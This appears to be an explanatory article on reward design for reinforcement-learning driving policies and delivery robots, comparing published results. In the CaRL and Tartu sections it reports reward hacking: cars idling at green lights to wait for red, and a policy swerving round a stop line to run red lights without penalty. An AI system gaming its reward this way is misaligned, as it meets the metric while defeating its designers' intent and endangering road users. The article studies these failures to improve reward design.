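The car trained with the lightest of the three penalties drove fast and crashed often. In 30 simulated runs, a car trained by plain reinforcement learning averaged 12.9 metres per second and collided in 10 per cent of runs. The full method in the same paper starts from a model of human driving and passes each plan through an optimiser that must keep the car clear of obstacles. It averaged 9.3 metres per second without a collision, and earned more reward (415 points against 344) despite driving more slowly. The researchers then tested their method on a real car on a closed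 road in Shanghai, with a mixture of real and simulated traffic. The car avoided an obstacle, a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in, but the paper gives no success rate for these tests.

Gao and colleagues tested their car on random roads for up to 50 seconds at a time. Collisions per trip give a misleading picture of their results, because some cars hardly moved. The last column divides the collision rate by the average distance:

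| Method | Trips with a collision | Average distance | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 8% | 56 m | 1.4 |
| DreamerV2, which learns a model of its surroundings | 29% | 209 m | 1.4 |
| The paper's method, ordinary training data | 26% | 234 m | 1.1 |
| The paper's method, extra crash data | 14% | 244 m | 0.6 |

SAC had the fewest collisions per trip but tied for the most per kilometre. A pavement robot company that reports incidents per delivery could mislead readers in the same way if its robots make very short trips.

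The extra crash data compensate for collisions becoming rare as a policy improves. The software stores the last moments before each collision or lane departure separately and draws up to half of its training examples from these stores. This share rises with the car's success rate, so training still includes crashes when the car rarely has them.

Cai and Hsu's penalty is more than a thousand times heavier than either of the other two when measured in driving time, but a heavy penalty alone did not produce good driving. A network that learned only from its own attempts became very timid, because it crashed too often to learn that driving faster could earn more reward. Another network, trained with the same reward on the experience of a planner that searches through possible futures, became too aggressive. In the limited training time, it learned the benefits of speed better than it learned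 to avoid collisions.

Combining that second network with the planner worked much better. The time to collision was below a third of a second in 0.66 per cent of steps, compared with 1 per cent for the planner alone, and the car's average speed fell from 3.5 to 3 metres per second. Such steps still occurred on average once every 50 seconds of driving.

### CaRL: rewarding the route

A reward with many terms has many weights that can be set wrongly. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of Roach, an earlier CARLA method that rewards a car at every step for travelling at the desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full reward with no risk of a crash. Some Roach cars learned to stay still when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with more training, but the fully trained cars still slowed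 down as they approached green lights, presumably to increase their chance of reaching a red one.

CaRL uses a single source of reward, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_i - T$$

RC is that percentage, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it doesn't. A speeding car therefore earns less for the same distance. A major violation such as a collision ends the episode, and T subtracts 1 more point for a collision or running a red light. Since the total is limited to 100, the car can't collect points forever by waiting at lights.

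This reward does very badly on the indifference test described earlier, because a car that crashes halfway scores 49 while a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an untrained car isn't penalised for setting off. They defend the reward by pointing out that only a complete trip without violations earns the full 100 points. The reward also gives no bonus for arriving early, apart from the effect of discounting, so a car loses little by slowing down for safety. This makes the failed test less worrying. But a delivery vehicle can't learn from this reward to stay in the depot in thick fog, because any progress scores better than none.

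The simple reward needed large batches of experience. When the software averaged over 256 steps for each update, Roach's reward gave the better driver, with a driving score of 34 out of 100 against 21. (The score multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each violation.) With 1,024 steps, CaRL's reward scored 38 and Roach's collapsed to 2, because many of its cars settled for not driving. Jaeger and colleagues then trained CaRL on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as Roach had, and compared it with other methods on 36 routes full of staged hazards:

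| Method | How it was made | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

Most of CaRL's lead over Roach probably comes from the extra training. When both were trained for 10 million steps, each with the batch size that suited its reward better, CaRL led by only 38 to 34. The simple reward helped mainly by making the longer training possible. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, still collided least, but it had an unfair advantage because it receives information about which hazard is coming. It also drove more slowly, at 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4.

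One change made during development shows how a single score can hide a gain in safety. The car originally saw 30 metres ahead, which is too little at higher speeds. Extending this to 78 metres, along with some changes to the route information, cut vehicle collisions from 1.41 to 0.91 per kilometre. But the driving score fell from 41 to 31, because the car took more wrong turns and completed less of its routes. Longer training later restored much of the lost route completion.

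CaRL also changed its reward for nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, where every test lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing, the car could receive no further reward, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. CaRL therefore added a small bonus for every step the car survived. A delivery robot could have the same problem if its reward stops at the customer's door but it still has to drive home. In nuPlan, CaRL scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions when other traffic followed its recorded path, compared with 98.1 for the best rule-based method.

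All of this took place in simulation, with exact positions for every vehicle and pedestrian. Jaeger and colleagues leave the transfer to real cars for future work.

### Gigaflow: learning among copies of itself

In *self-play*, the same learned policy drives every vehicle in the simulator, so the traffic improves along with the learner. By contrast, simulated cars that follow hand-written rules are predictable, and cars replayed from recordings don't react to the learner. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used self-play at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. It covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine.

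The reward covers reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Unusually, every road user gets its own random weights for these terms, and the policy receives its own weights as an input. Some drivers are therefore cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. None of them can see the others' weights, so each has to learn to handle drivers whose priorities it doesn't know. An engineer can later choose a cautious set of weights without retraining the policy.

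Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, who tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, give their own version of the formula. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and waypoints are about 5 seconds apart. A collision with another vehicle changes the reward by

$$r = -C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. For a driver with C = 1, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, equal to eight waypoints or 40 seconds of driving. For a driver with C = 0.1, it subtracts less than one waypoint is worth. During the last part of training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a vehicle with C below 0.1, although such vehicles would appear in only about 19 per cent of random pairs. A careful driver had trouble avoiding a reckless one.

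The Gigaflow policy did very well on standard tests it had not trained for. In 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. They attribute the rest to scenes that began with the car already in a collision, typically with a pedestrian, and to simulated drivers who made a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car. In 1,118 nuPlan scenes, the policy had 15 collisions, none of which they considered its fault.

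They also report more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents in simulated traffic made up of copies of the policy. The Waymo scenes last between 8 and 14 seconds each, so they total 100 to 170 hours. Five avoidable collisions in that time is one every 20 to 34 hours. The two figures measure different things, and recorded scenes may be more eventful than ordinary driving, but the gap is far too large to treat 17.5 years as a forecast for real streets.

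In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), planners trained by self-play with a simple reward almost never caused collisions with copies of themselves. They caused collisions more often in traffic that followed a standard formula for human driving, and training for up to 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. The paper describes Gigaflow's random weights as an effective but compute-intensive remedy. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead adds some recorded human driving to the training so that the policy learns conventions that people share.

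### Traffic rules that the reward leaves out

The cars in the Tartu experiment developed such a private convention. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases, although it had priority by law and a human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The reward did not include stop lines, and the cars had learned some other way of deciding who goes first.

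On one set of CARLA routes, the better of their two policies had fewer vehicle collisions per kilometre than Gigaflow, 0.02 against 0.07. But that policy's driving score was only 29 out of 100, compared with Gigaflow's 93, largely because of traffic violations, including 2.2 red lights run per kilometre.

The researchers watched 110 of the red-light violations. About 84 per cent occurred because the two simulators defined a violation differently. The researchers' own simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line on red, while CARLA also counts a car that has passed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes. The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the car's own lane, so the car swung into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and ran the light without a penalty.

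The red-light penalty was at most 1 point, equal to the reward for four waypoints, or about 20 seconds of driving. In training, no light stayed in one state for more than 10 seconds, so waiting lost little reward. On a real street with a one-minute red light, the same weights might favour driving through whenever the road looked clear.

At crossings, the policy stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians who were waiting at the kerb. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent of cases, passed behind them in 71 per cent and cut in front of them in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues report a yielding rate of 85 per cent in these cases because they count passing behind as yielding, though a pedestrian with a pushchair might not.

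The researchers propose separate penalties for driving past people who are waiting to cross and for being inside a junction on red. Other rules are harder to turn into numbers. The researchers have not yet found a general way for software to decide whether a car gave way properly at a stop line, so they can't include that in the reward. They also did not test their policies in the real world, and the policies relied on perfect knowledge of every object nearby.

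A safety filter can catch some of what the reward misses. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it trains its planner partly by self-play and uses a separate layer to check proposed paths for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one. Its description includes no test results. A collision check would not stop a truck from running a red light on an empty road, so the other constraints have to include traffic rules.

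### Broken shelters and a red light

Much less is public about how pavement robots learn. Coco Robotics' account of its training, for example, omits how many points a robot loses for hitting something or crossing on red. The road-vehicle rewards are the closest published guide, and two incidents in 2026 suggest where they would be inadequate.

In March, delivery robots broke two bus shelters in Chicago. In October, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on a red light, and up to nine bus passengers were reportedly hurt. No known source ties either event to a reward that gave too much weight to speed. A faulty sensor, an outdated map, a braking failure or a remote operator's mistake could lead to the same result, as could hand-written software that uses no reward.

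The incidents are still useful for checking a reward, because a designer can ask what the robot would have lost in each case:

| Outcome | Under an ordinary collision penalty | What the reward would need |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a glass shelter | Same as bumping a kerb, if the penalty is flat | A larger penalty for fragile objects |
| Entering a crossing on red | Nothing | A penalty for every step in the crossing on red |
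| Making another vehicle brake hard | Nothing | A penalty for the braking that the robot causes |
| Blocking a ramp or a bus stop | Nothing | A penalty for time spent in people's way |

The shelter is the easiest problem to fix. Laser scanners and cameras also have trouble detecting glass panels, so the simulator would have to include the panels and reproduce how poorly the sensors detect them. Otherwise the robot could learn to avoid simulated shelters perfectly and still drive into a real one.

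Harm on a bus needs a different kind of term. Suppose a bus is travelling at speed u and a robot enters its path d metres ahead. Ignoring the driver's reaction time, the bus has to brake at u²/2d to stop before reaching the robot. A reward could subtract

$$k\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{u^2}{2d} - a_0\right)$$

where a₀ is the hardest braking that the designer is willing to impose on others and k is a weight. Sisask and colleagues already penalise a car for its own acceleration above 3 m/s², and the same figure would do as a starting value for a₀. A bus at 10 metres per second needs 2.5 m/s² to stop in 20 metres, so the robot would lose nothing. With only 12 metres, the bus needs 4.2 m/s² and the robot would lose 1.2k points, whether or not the bus touches it. For a bus with standing passengers, a₀ should probably be lower.

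The formula doesn't depend on how simulated bus drivers behave. If the designer instead measured how hard the simulated bus braked, the robot would look harmless in recorded traffic, because recorded vehicles never react to it.

A rule outside the reward is a simpler and stricter way to handle red lights. A filter can hold the robot at the kerb until its cameras have identified a green signal and its predicted crossing time fits within the green phase. The robot would sometimes wait through a whole cycle because a parked van hid the light, and if the reward included a time penalty, it would lose a few points each time.
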